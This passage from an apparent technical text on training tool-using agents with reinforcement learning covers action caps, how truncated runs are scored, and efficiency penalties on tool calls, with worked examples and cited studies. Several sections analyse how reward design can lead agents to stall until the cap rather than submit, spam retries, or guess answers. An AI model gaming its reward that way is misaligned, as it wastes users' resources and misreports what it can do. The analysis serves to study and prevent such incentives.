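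The same approach improved Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with a larger budget at test time. In this case, a patch that passed the tests received a reward of 1, a patch that failed received 0, and a run that crashed, timed out or otherwise left no usable patch received −0.2. Running out of time therefore scored worse than submitting a wrong patch, which gave the agent an incentive to finish.

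## Hard limits on actions and the runs that hit them

A hard cap limits how many actions a hopeless run can take, but it does not discourage any attempt below that limit. The right cap depends on how much successful runs vary in length. Suppose a task has five steps, and each call has a 50% chance of completing the next one. The agent then needs ten calls on average. On an impossible task, it keeps calling until the cap stops it.

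| Cap on calls | Solvable tasks completed | Average calls, solvable task | Calls, impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 8.8 | 10 |
| 15 | 94% | 9.8 | 15 |
| 20 | 99.4% | 10.0 | 20 |
| 40 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 40 |

A cap of 10 calls matches the average number needed, but it cuts off 38% of runs on solvable tasks, and nearly all of those runs would have succeeded with ten more calls. When the cap is raised from 20 to 40, the agent completes less than 1% more of the solvable tasks and makes twice as many calls on every impossible one.

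Real coding agents show a similar levelling off. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32B agent and varied its turn limit on SWE-bench Verified from 25 to 150. The share of issues it solved rose significantly at first and flattened beyond 125 turns. The agent had learned from example runs by two other models, whose successes mostly took 20 to 60 turns. Only about 5% of the issues those models solved took more than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens. A limit based on their runs would have been too low for the agent, which averaged 111 turns once fully trained.

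Raising a limit on text can stop helping much earlier. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), another 32B coding agent, gained at most 2 points when its context limit rose from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lowered a search agent's cap from 8 turns to 6. Its average score fell from 65.0 to 62.4 on questions that combine several facts, and from 51.0 to 50.2 on GAIA.

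Training can also push an agent towards its cap. Before reward training, Song and colleagues' agent averaged about 94 turns per issue and solved 57.8% of issues. Afterwards it averaged 111 turns and solved 61.4%, and its runs most often ended between turns 120 and 140, just short of the 150-turn limit. It ran more shell commands and made more edits, which the researchers describe as more active debugging, but they did not measure how many of the extra actions were useful. The agent could see how many turns it had left, which may have helped it use them.

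### Three ways to score a truncated run

A truncated run is one that the cap stops before the agent has finished. The trainer can score it in several ways:

- **Zero reward** treats the run as a failure.
- **Partial reward** tests whatever the agent has produced so far and gives reduced credit if it passes.
- **Masking** leaves the run out of the training update, so training neither rewards nor punishes its actions.

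The case for masking a truncated run is that it may have been close to a correct answer, and a zero reward would make all its actions less likely, including the good ones. Masking for this reason began with models that write out long reasoning, where researchers call it overlong filtering.

In an example with four runs at one task, two are correct, one finishes with a wrong answer, and the cap stops the fourth. The table shows their advantages under GRPO.

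| Scoring of the truncated run | Correct runs | Finished wrong run | Truncated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Half reward, if its work passes | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| Masked, but counted in the average as 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | no update |
| Masked and left out of the average | +0.71 | −1.41 | no update |

With masking, the truncated run escapes the penalty that the finished failure receives. This creates an incentive to run out the clock. Let b be the group's average reward, and q the chance that the agent's current answer is correct. Without the division by the standard deviation,

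expected advantage of submitting now = q − b.

A masked run contributes zero advantage. If b is 0.6 and the agent has a 10% chance of being right, submitting has an expected advantage of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Continuing until the cap is therefore better than submitting, and the agent may also find a correct answer before then.

This conclusion is derived from the incentives, and it does not require the agent to reason about the cap. Training never reinforces a masked run, but it makes the agent less likely to submit in situations where submitting usually fails. The agent becomes more likely to do something else in those situations, such as run another search or another test.

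Giving truncated runs zero reward removes the advantage of reaching the action cap. An agent with no chance of success then gets the same reward whether it submits a wrong answer or reaches the cap. Training favors submitting an answer only if a truncated run scores below a wrong answer, as with the −0.2 that Pu and colleagues used.

### Evidence that masking makes outputs longer

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of reward training for coding models, provides the closest direct test. It varied how much masking it applied to responses that reached the length limit. With more masking, responses grew faster and settled closer to the limit, as the derivation predicts. A 30% masking rate made them grow about as fast as complete masking did. However, the experiment measured response length, not the number of tool calls.

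With complete masking, performance rose quickly and then declined, while less masking gave a slower rise to a higher peak. The best final performance came from masking a response at the limit only if it had not given a wrong answer and did not repeat itself, so a response that fills its remaining space with repetition is still penalised. A similar rule for agents could mask truncated runs that were making progress and penalise those that ended in near-identical calls.

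Results from 2025 on mathematical and code reasoning had already raised doubts about masking. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) starts from the fact that a model's accuracy has two parts:

accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy of the finished responses.

If 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are right, accuracy is 42%. Raising the share that finish to 90% raises accuracy to 63%, even if the reasoning is no better. The Skywork researchers feared that a zero reward for truncated responses would teach the model only to write less, so they tried several forms of masking. Masking slowed the decline in response length. But when they penalised truncated responses, the model used tokens more efficiently and still improved in later stages of training. After step 100, accuracy also rose among responses that finished.

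Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes other results on masking as mixed. It cites Liu and others, who found that masking did little for tasks that need very long reasoning but improved accuracy and clarity on short and medium ones. It also cites Du and others, who found that it made outputs grow too quickly.

### Conflicting results for coding agents

Together AI trained DeepSWE from Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 software tasks, without first fine-tuning it on example runs. The trainer masked every run that reached the context limit, the step limit or the 20-minute time limit. This method, which Together AI calls compact filtering, prevented or delayed a collapse in reward in a comparison on a 14B model.

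Together AI gives two reasons for masking truncated runs. First, an agent may write a correct patch by accident in its first ten steps, fail to notice, and then edit unrelated files until the cap stops it. If the trainer tests the final code and gives a reward of 1, it reinforces the aimless edits too. Second, with masking, an agent earns a reward only if it submits, which should encourage it to test its work first. This argument supports masking over full credit for truncated runs, but not over a zero reward, which would also withhold credit for the accidental patch.

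The other reason is that the agent wrote less per response and took more steps during training with the filter. Together AI sees this as a move from excessive thinking at each step to reasoning across steps, but the derivation about running out the clock also predicts more steps. Together AI shows this trend only for a run with the filter, so the result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

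Song and colleagues tried the same masking on their agent and got the opposite result. The reward declined steadily until training collapsed. Their agent often got stuck writing and changing tests without submitting, and early in training about 20% of runs reached a limit. When the researchers tested the code these runs left behind, it solved the issue in 24.3% of them. About one run in 20 therefore contained a correct patch but received no reward.

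The paper attributes the failure to submit mainly to the agent's lack of confidence. The agent kept checking code that already worked, or wrote tests so strict that correct code failed them. The extra attempts in these runs were wasted because the task was already done.

The solution was to submit the current code automatically whenever a run reached a limit:

- If the agent submitted its patch itself, the reward was 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
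- If the run reached a limit on turns, tokens or time, the reward was 0.5 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
- If the container that held the code failed to start, the trainer masked the run, because the agent had not caused the problem.

With this reward, training remained stable and runs became longer. The half reward gives an agent with a working patch a reason to submit it. If the patch has a 60% chance of passing, submitting it has an expected reward of 0.6, while rechecking it until the cap has an expected reward of 0.3. But an agent with no chance of success gets zero either way, so this reward does not discourage repeated attempts at impossible tasks.

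Song and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in the starting model and the tasks. DeepSWE began without fine-tuning on example runs and used R2E-Gym, a set of relatively simple tasks. Song and colleagues' agent had already learned from long runs on more varied and difficult tasks. They also used four runs per task where DeepSWE used eight, so each masked run removed a larger share of the group. Neither project tested these factors separately, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

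In *VERLTOOL*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide weak support for it. They also trained a Qwen3 model without earlier fine-tuning on R2E-Gym tasks, and masked runs that timed out, crashed or became too long. Their 8B agent improved from 10.4% to 19.5% on SWE-bench Verified. They did not train a version without masking, so the result shows only that masking can work under these conditions.

*ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific software into training tasks for agents, also reports that masking helped. An agent trained without it peaked and then collapsed. The researchers checked whether the collapse came from a growing mismatch between the software that generates runs and the software that trains on them, and their measurements suggested that it did not.

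The *ScienceIDE* results also show that masking does not always lead agents to continue until they hit the limit. On one codebase, the share of truncated runs fell from 39.5% to 6.6% during training, the average run shortened from 34.7 turns to 24.5, and reward rose from 0.43 to 0.83. On another, the share of truncated runs fell from 34.1% to 23.8%, and reward rose from 0.38 to 0.60. These results are compatible with the derivation, because an agent that usually succeeds gains from submitting. An agent has an incentive to continue when it expects to do worse than its group.

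Cursor decided not to mask overlong runs for Composer 2, a much larger coding agent, after small-scale tests showed no benefit. Composer 2 also reaches the length limit less often because it can summarise its own work and continue from the summary, so how overlong runs are scored has less effect. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so training favours summaries that keep the information the agent needs.

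### Keeping truncated runs in the group average

In search agents, masking has done better than counting truncated runs as failures. Zeng and colleagues found that 10–15% of their agent's runs reached a limit on turns or tokens before giving a valid answer. They masked these runs but still counted them in the group average. When they trained on the truncated runs as negative examples instead, scores fell on all the benchmarks they compared.

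| Benchmark | Masked | Trained on as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Questions combining several facts | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 47.5 | 45.7 |
| WebWalkerQA, website navigation | 47.4 | 43.2 |
| GAIA | 51.0 | 49.7 |

Whether truncated runs count toward the group average affects how strongly a wrong answer is penalized. Zeng and colleagues gave a truncated run a reward of −0.2, a properly formatted wrong answer 0, and a fully correct answer 1.2. Suppose a group has one correct run, one wrong run and two truncated runs. If the trainer ignored the truncated runs, the wrong run would get an advantage of −1. Counting them lowers the average, and the wrong run gets only −0.34. The agent therefore has less reason to avoid submitting an uncertain answer.

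If every run that finishes is wrong, training still encourages the agent to finish, even though it cannot do the task. With two wrong answers scored 0 and two truncated runs scored −0.2, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +1. This saves calls but may also teach the agent to guess. It would be better to reward an honest report that the agent could not find the answer.

These agents are not directly comparable to SWE-Master. A search agent capped at 8 turns has much less room to stall until the limit than a coding agent with 150 turns. A truncated search run also contains no answer to test, whereas a truncated coding run leaves code that can be tested.

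### When masking removes most of the data

Masking works only if enough runs finish for the model to learn from. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reasoning run that stalled because many good responses were longer than the limit. A recommended setting masked all of them, which discarded most of the batch. The remaining responses to a problem often all passed or all failed, which left no training signal. The loss curve did not show the cause.

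Suppose each task has a group of eight runs, and each run that finishes has a 50% chance of being correct. If every run finishes, 99% of groups contain both a correct and a wrong answer. If 75% of runs reach the cap and the trainer masks them, only 41% of groups contain both among the remaining runs.

Verma solved this by raising the limit so that the long responses could finish. Giving truncated responses zero reward would have kept them in the update, but it would have penalised reasoning just for being too long for the cap. Developers can catch the problem by tracking what share of runs the mask removes and checking some of the removed runs by hand. The cap is too low if those runs were making progress, but raising it would only lengthen runs that were repeating themselves.

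### Stopping a run when it no longer makes progress

A fixed cap stops a run that is still gaining information after the same number of actions as one that is repeating itself. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) studies tasks in which a model has to gather missing information over several turns. Its stopping rule, T³, is instead meant to end a run when further turns have become uninformative.

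A failed run may begin with sensible questions and end with a long series of useless ones, which can reduce the credit, measured as advantage, that the good beginning receives. To test this, the researchers compared the average advantage of the first 500 tokens in failed runs with and without the ending. Cutting off the ending raised the advantage, and cutting more aggressively raised it further.

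The benefit depends on how training assigns credit. The experiment used a critic, which gives different tokens different advantages. Under GRPO, all tokens in a run share one advantage, so removing a useless ending does not protect the beginning if the run still gets a reward of zero. Removing the ending still saves calls and keeps the repeated text out of training.

Stopping early can also end a run that would have succeeded, a risk that a high cap avoids. An agent searching for an obscure page may get nothing new from several queries before one succeeds. A rule that stops the agent after three uninformative calls would save calls on hopeless tasks but lose some of these successes. A low cap has the same trade-off, but the rule can save more calls because it doesn't stop long runs that are still productive.

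### Raising the limit during training

Developers can start training with a low limit and raise it later, which reduces the number of calls in early runs. In the five-step example at the start of this section, if a fifth of tasks are impossible, the agent makes 9 calls per task with a limit of 10 and 16 with a limit of 40. The lower limit reduces calls by 44%, but the agent also completes fewer tasks.

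Whether a low starting limit does harm depends on how truncated runs are scored. A limit of 10 actions cuts off 38% of runs on solvable tasks. If these runs receive zero reward, training discourages actions that would have worked under a higher limit. Masking the runs avoids this penalty but leaves fewer long runs to learn from. A low starting limit is therefore safest when the first tasks fit within it and the limit rises as tasks become harder.

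Verma reports that a search agent was failing questions that needed two or three searches because it ran out of turns. Verma raised the cap to 4 turns and continued training from a saved version of the agent. Accuracy on these questions rose by about 15 percentage points. Verma concludes that the agent already knew how to search again and had only lacked enough turns. But the agent also trained under the new limit, so it may have learned to use the extra turns better.

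This was a single increase from a very low limit, so it is little evidence of what the best schedule is. Raising the limit only after training may also work, as it seemed to for Pu and colleagues' agent.

### Time limits after deployment

A deployed agent learns nothing from a truncated run, but the task still has to be handled. The user could receive the unfinished work, or another model can take over. In the early training runs that Song and colleagues examined, only about a quarter of the truncated runs had already solved the issue, so anyone using unfinished work would need to check it.

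Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, studied the second approach. A timeout cascade gives a task to a small model first. If that model runs out of time or fails, a large model starts again from the original code. Let s be the average cost of the small model's attempt, L the cost of the large model, and f the share of tasks the small model solves. If the costs are the same across tasks,

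average cost of the cascade = s + (1 − f)L.

The cascade saves money when s is less than fL. If the small model costs a quarter as much as the large one and solves 40% of tasks, the total cost is 0.85L, a saving of 15%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea with GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters, and GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion. They simulated different time limits using recorded runs of both models on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

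| | Large model only | Cascade, 120-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, all tasks | 2,585 | 2,160 |
| GPU-hours, easy tasks | 821 | 546 |
| Issues solved | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| Average time per task | 41.6 minutes | 84.5 minutes |

The cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours but took about twice as long. With a 30-minute limit for the small model, the average time was 65.5 minutes and the saving in GPU-hours was smaller. The approach therefore suits background work better than work a user is waiting for.

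These results do not support a strict time limit. The cascade saved the most with a limit of 120 minutes, the maximum length of any run in the study, so the small model had as much time as it would have had without the limit. Shorter limits often stopped it on tasks it would have solved, and the large model then had to start from scratch.

Much of the benefit came from knowing when the small model had failed. In the simulation, the benchmark's own tests checked the small model's patch, and the large model took over if the patch did not pass. A developer fixing a new bug usually has no such tests, and if the available tests accept a wrong patch, the large model never gets the task. The perfect check also helps explain why the cascade solved more issues than the large model alone, since every failed first attempt was followed by a second.

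Zhou and colleagues also simulated a system that was given each task's difficulty for a person and sent hard tasks directly to the large model. It reduced GPU-hours by 17.9%, only slightly more than the cascade. Most of the benchmark's tasks were easy or medium, so the small model made few attempts at hard ones. With more hard tasks, failed first attempts would offset more of the cascade's reduction in GPU-hours.

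## Penalties for actions and rewards for efficiency

Developers can also discourage waste through the reward itself. The simplest way is to subtract a flat price for every call. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each call costs 0.1. If a task needs 8 calls and the agent succeeds half the time, attempting it has an expected reward of

0.5 − 8 × 0.1 = −0.3.

An agent that gives up immediately gets 0, so training favours giving up. Under the stopping rule derived earlier, this is the right decision if a call really costs a tenth of what a correct answer is worth. But developers often set the penalty only to remove wasted calls, and a penalty this high also removes attempts they want.

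One remedy is to subtract the price only when the answer is correct, which makes it a gated efficiency reward. The same attempt is then worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.1, so trying beats giving up. It still doesn't beat guessing. An agent that answers without any calls and is right 15% of the time has an expected reward of 0.15. Let p be the chance of success with n calls and g the chance that a guess is right. Trying beats guessing only if the price c satisfies

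c < (1 − g/p) ÷ n.

In this example, c must be below 0.0875. With the same chances on a task that needs 40 calls, c must be below 0.0175. A single penalty for both tasks must therefore be below 0.0175, which does little to discourage wasted calls on the shorter task.

Gating also removes the action penalty from failed runs. As with discounting, continuing is then never worse than stopping, as long as a late success still earns some reward.

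*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed penalty on a search agent. When trained on the outcome alone, the agent searched in almost every run by step 50, and the share of searches it made after it already had enough evidence rose to about 50%. This is more direct evidence that outcome rewards encourage redundant searching than the diagnosis of released models described earlier, because it follows one agent through training. Adding a fixed penalty for searching made the agent search much less, but its accuracy fell below that of the agent trained on the outcome alone, and training collapsed around step 250. A smaller penalty might have done less damage.

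### A free allowance that grows with the task

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, let the agent make some extra calls for free. They trained models on generated tasks in 20 simulated services, such as a bank, a calendar and a shop. Each task had a reference solution, and part of the reward was the share of its calls that the agent made. That alone encourages extra calls, as with the chemistry agent trained on recall, so they subtracted

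penalty = 0.5 × calls above the allowance ÷ allowance.

The allowance is 1.5 times the number of calls in the reference solution, rounded up. If the reference solution uses 4 calls, the allowance is 6. The penalty is then 0 for up to 6 calls, 0.25 for 9 calls and 0.5 for 12.

The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so each call beyond the sixth reduces the reward by 0.0125. Completing one of the four reference calls adds 0.125. Leaving aside the reward's other terms, a further attempt at a missing call raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of success. The penalty also applies to failed runs, so an agent that is making no progress has a reason to stop.

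To test the allowance, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with different versions of the penalty and scored it on three benchmarks for tool use.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Trained without the penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty on every call above the reference | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Penalty only above the allowance | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

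Without the unpenalized extra calls, the penalty did worse than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks. This suggests that penalizing every call above the minimum can harm an agent that sometimes needs to explore. The evidence is weak, because removing the unpenalized calls lowered the BFCL score by 6.6 points, while regenerating the training data with a different model lowered it by 6.4, which the researchers describe as within noise.

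Setting the allowance also requires knowing how many calls a task needs. This number is easy to get for generated tasks with reference solutions, but it is rarely available for real software issues.

### Charging for searches beyond the shortest success

Without a reference solution, a trainer can estimate the number of calls a task needs from the agent's own successful runs. Tang and colleagues have the agent attempt each question several times with search switched off and several times with it on. The penalty depends on the results:

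- If at least two runs without search are correct, every search carries a penalty.
- If no run without search is correct but some with search are, only searches beyond the fewest in any correct run carry a penalty.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers. If the shortest correct run made 2 searches, a correct run with 3 is penalized for one extra search and a correct run with 5 for three. Tang and colleagues first train on the outcome alone and add the penalty once accuracy stops improving, so that the agent learns to use search before it learns to limit its searches.

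Adding the penalty cut the 3B agent's searches from about 2.0 per question to below 1.0, with a slight and temporary drop in answer quality. On seven question sets, the final agent answered 45.8% correctly with 1.13 searches per question. An agent trained with the penalty from the start answered 40.9% correctly with 0.95 searches. Training in two stages therefore raised accuracy by about five points and added about 0.2 searches per question.

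A 7B agent trained the same way answered 48.7% of questions correctly with an average of 0.97 searches. HiPRAG, a rival method that rewards individual search steps, was about one point more accurate, at 49.8%, but used more than twice as many searches, at 2.19.

*LightSearcher* (Lan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a bonus for correct answers. The bonus is largest when the agent matches the fewest searches it has needed for that question, and it shrinks exponentially with each extra search. The agent made 39.6% fewer searches than an earlier one at comparable accuracy. It also received written advice drawn from past runs, so the bonus may explain only part of the reduction. *Beacon* (2026) concerns models that use code to reason about images. It reduces the reward for a correct run that used code, but only if another run in the group was correct without code.

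### Scaling the reward by the fewest calls

OTC, short for "optimal tool calls", also compares each run with the agent's shortest success, but multiplies the reward by a factor instead of subtracting a penalty. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, keep a record of the fewest calls in any correct run at each question so far. Let n be that number and m the number of calls in the current run. If n is at least 1, their formula simplifies to

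factor = sin(πm ÷ (m + n)).

With n = 2, a correct run earns a reward of 1 with 2 calls, 0.95 with 3, 0.87 with 4 and 0.59 with 8. A wrong answer earns 0 however many calls it makes.

This penalty rarely discourages a useful retry. Suppose the shortest success took 3 calls, and the agent takes 4 because one call fails and it has to correct it. The agent earns 0.97 if its answer is right, whereas it would have earned nothing by giving up after the failed call.

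If the agent has ever answered the question correctly without a call, n is 0 and the factor is

cos(πm ÷ (2m + c)),

where c is the limit on calls in a run. With a limit of 4, a correct answer earns 0.87 after one call, 0.71 after two and 0.5 after four. In these experiments, the factor for a correct run never fell below 0.5. An attempt with a 50% chance of success is therefore worth at least 0.25, which beats the guess worth 0.15.

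Wang and colleagues also tried adding the efficiency term to the reward for correctness. The agent then earned more by making fewer calls, even when its answer was wrong. Multiplying the two terms avoids this, because a wrong answer gets zero however few calls the agent makes.

They compared OTC with Search-R1, the earlier search agent trained on outcomes, using two training methods. Under GRPO, the factor depends on how a run compares with the shortest successful run. Under PPO, an older method that doesn't sample a group of runs per question, they used the cosine formula throughout, so every call lowers the reward. The table shows the Search-R1 result first and then the OTC result for NQ (a set of single-fact questions) and HotpotQA.

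| Model and method | NQ, correct | NQ, calls | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 | 27.9% → 26.0% | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| 3B, GRPO | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.43 → 1.01 | 31.2% → 36.5% | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9% → 44.4% | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.1% → 36.6% | 2.11 → 1.01 |

The 3B model lost accuracy when every call lowered its reward, but gained accuracy when the reward depended on the shortest successful attempt. This fits the argument against penalizing every call, although the 7B model trained with PPO did about as well as before.

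On competition maths, OTC halved the number of Python tool calls a 1.5B model made. The model's accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0% on both test sets, which is one more wrong answer out of 30 on each. OTC cut a 7B model's calls by about two-thirds, with one more wrong answer on one set and no loss on the other.

One weakness of this method is that a lucky guess can set the record. If a guess is right 15% of the time, ten guesses have an 80% chance of producing at least one correct answer. After one correct guess, the formula treats the question as needing no calls.

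### A budget fixed before training

Ye and colleagues avoid this problem in CARE-PO by setting a reference budget for each task before training. A judge model reduces a successful run to its essential steps, and a second prompt checks that the result is realistic. The number of steps becomes the budget. The judge also lists the evidence the agent needs to find. For 300 training tasks, the original runs had 7 to 12 calls and the budgets were 3 to 5.

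The reward is the value of the result multiplied by an efficiency factor:

efficiency factor = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u)),

u = charged calls ÷ budget + share of the required evidence not found.

The output of tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The setting γ controls how steeply the factor falls as calls increase. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts as two calls. For a 4-call task where γ = 1, all the evidence is found and no calls are repeated, the factor is as follows:

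| Calls | u | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.50 |

If four of the 8 calls were exact repeats, the factor would be 0.52 instead of 0.62.

In the example that opened the section, this reward favors gathering evidence over guessing. An agent that guesses correctly without making any calls has found none of the evidence, so u is 1 and the factor is 1. Guessing therefore has an expected reward of 0.15. If the task's budget is 8, an 8-call attempt that finds the evidence and succeeds half the time has an expected reward of at least 0.5. Even if the judge had wrongly set the budget at 4, the attempt's expected reward would be about 0.31.

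Failed runs earn partial credit for the evidence they found, at most 0.3 before the efficiency factor is applied and 0.45 after. A correct run earns at least 0.5. Extra calls reduce the partial credit too, so an agent that has found some evidence but can't finish has a reason to stop. An agent that has found no evidence gets zero however many calls it makes.

The formula strongly discourages the first few wasted calls but does little to stop a loop that has already run for a long time. In the table, going from 4 calls to 8 lowers the factor by 0.38, but going from 12 to 20 lowers it by only about 0.02.

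In practice, training still shortened such loops. Ye and colleagues tested the method on GAIA and also trained their own version of OTC with the same models and tools. CARE-PO has a low-effort and a high-effort setting, and the user chooses between them in the prompt.

| Version | 4B: correct | 4B: calls | 9B: correct | 9B: calls | 27B: correct | 27B: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 27.5% | 8.27 | 40.2% | 8.26 | 51.3% | 10.66 |
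| OTC | 28.1% | 4.14 | 40.6% | 5.01 | 52.1% | 5.57 |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 31.9% | 5.01 | 39.8% | 3.42 | 57.4% | 5.20 |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 31.9% | 7.60 | 43.8% | 4.44 | 54.7% | 6.12 |

The share of the 9B model's runs that reached the 20-call limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4% at low effort. The judge classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats and another 20% as returning nothing new. This is good evidence that an efficiency reward can reduce retry spamming in particular. But the judge classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

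The study has no agent trained on the outcome alone, so the higher accuracy may come from training in general. On four sets of shorter questions, where there was less waste to remove, the 9B model became less accurate at both effort settings. On one set, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort. The 4B and 27B models showed no significant loss on these questions.

The results for OTC suggest that a gated reward can also shorten failed runs, even though it doesn't penalize calls in those runs. About 40% of the released 9B model's runs succeeded. Even if successful runs had averaged as many calls as failed ones and then dropped to zero calls, the overall average would have fallen by only 3.3 calls. It fell by 3.25, and nearly all of the 20-call runs were failures, so the failed runs must have become shorter too. A likely reason is the spillover between similar situations described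 earlier, since an agent that learns to stop searching in successful runs may also search less in failed ones.

### Should the reference point change during training?

Ye and colleagues argue for a fixed budget because the agent's shortest success changes during training. A standard based on it becomes stricter if runs get shorter, which pushes the agent to shorten them again.

Tang and colleagues argue the opposite. In their experiments, the share of questions that the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When they used the original model's results to decide which questions needed a search and never updated those decisions, accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 45.8% when they kept updating them.

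The two arguments concern different quantities. Whether an agent needs to look something up depends on what it already knows, which changes during training, while the number of steps needed to collect several pieces of evidence depends more on the task. A trainer could therefore keep checking whether a question needs search, but fix the budget for questions that do. Neither study tested this combination.

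CARE-PO did better than OTC on most comparisons in the GAIA table, but its fixed budget may explain only part of the difference. CARE-PO also applies an extra penalty to repeats, checks for missing evidence and adds a stored successful run to each group.

### Lower prices on harder tasks

Some designs charge less for calls when the agent often fails at a task, so that the price doesn't discourage exploration. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, measure difficulty d as the share of a group's runs that fail. They multiply each run's reward by

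d + (1 − d) × e^(−extra calls),

where extra calls are those beyond the fewest in a correct run of the group. Two extra calls reduce the reward for a correct answer to 0.35 if a quarter of the runs fail, but only to 0.89 if seven-eighths do. At least two of the 16 runs in each group must work without tools, which shows whether the task needs them.

Adding this penalty to the rest of the method cut a 7B model's calls on HotpotQA from 3.49 to 1.99 per question and raised its answer score from 51.2 to 54.1. On maths, where the model made only about one call per problem, the number barely changed.

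The method gives badly formatted runs a reward of −1. Multiplying a negative reward by a smaller efficiency factor makes it less negative, so by the formula a badly formatted run is penalized less if it made more calls. An efficiency factor therefore works as intended only on rewards that are zero or positive.

*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) subtracts a penalty only from correct runs on tasks where more than a fifth of the group succeeds. Compared with GRPO, this reduced a 7B model's calls on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem and raised its accuracy from 91.0% to 92.8%. On harder competition problems, its calls fell by 22% to 29%, and its accuracy changed by between −2.4 and +3.3 points.

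Smaller action penalties on hard tasks protect useful exploration, but agents are also most likely to keep retrying without success on these tasks, and neither design gives them much reason to stop.

### A price that falls as the run gets longer

Cursor used a different kind of penalty to train its coding agent Composer 2. It subtracts a penalty for total effort x, a weighted sum of

- the tokens in the model's thinking, tool calls and final message,
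- the tokens in the tools' output,
- the number of tool calls and the number of turns.

The penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q)),

where k and q set the curvature. Taking the derivative gives the price of one more unit of effort, (1 + kx)^(−q). The penalty keeps growing, but each further unit adds less than the one before, which makes the curve concave. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the price of a unit falls from 1 at the start to a third after 8 units and a tenth after 99.

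Cursor's reason is that an extra step matters more on an easy task than on one where the agent may make hundreds of calls. A flat penalty of 0.01 per call would add up to 3 over 300 calls, three times the reward for a correct answer in the examples above. If x counts only calls, and the penalty per call starts at 0.01 but falls at the rate set by k = 1 and q = 0.5, the total for 300 calls is 0.33, so a hard task remains worth attempting.

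Cursor reports that such penalties taught the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. Parallel calls reduce the number of turns, but not necessarily the number of calls. Cursor did not publish a comparison with a flat penalty or no penalty, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

The penalty should deter loops least late in a run, when another attempt adds the least to it. This is an inference from the formula, since Cursor did not measure repeated calls. An agent that starts with the uniform prior used earlier estimates its chance of success after n failures as 1/(n + 2). If every attempt adds a penalty of 0.05, the next attempt breaks even after 18 failures. If the added penalty starts at 0.05 and falls as in the example, the next attempt breaks even only after about 400.

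The penalty added by each turn falls as x grows, but the compute each turn uses rises, because the model has to reread a growing context. Counting the tokens in tool output helps a little, since a loop that returns long error logs then adds to x faster. But the penalty per token also falls as x grows.

### When small penalties become large advantages

The size of a penalty can matter much less than developers expect, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take four correct runs with penalties from 0.01 to 0.04:

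| Penalty | Reward | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | +1.34 | +0.015 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | +0.45 | +0.005 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | −0.45 | −0.005 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | −1.34 | −0.015 |

In the rainfall example, right answers got +1 and wrong answers got −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of 0.03 between two correct runs affect training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong. Making every penalty a hundred times smaller would not help, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

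A penalty on calls works as intended only in groups with both right and wrong answers. If two runs are correct with penalties of 0.01 and 0.04 and the other two are wrong, the correct runs get advantages of +1.03 and +0.97. As the agent improves, more groups consist entirely of correct runs, and in those groups the number of calls determines the whole update. Even a very small penalty can then push the agent to cut calls until it starts making mistakes. The resulting wrong answers restore the signal for correctness, but by then the agent may have lost useful behaviors.

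Cursor avoids the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation. According to its report, the division greatly exaggerates small differences in behaviour when all runs are equally correct. Without the division, the advantages in the table stay between −0.015 and +0.015, compared with −0.5 for wrong answers and +0.5 for right answers in a group where half the answers are right.

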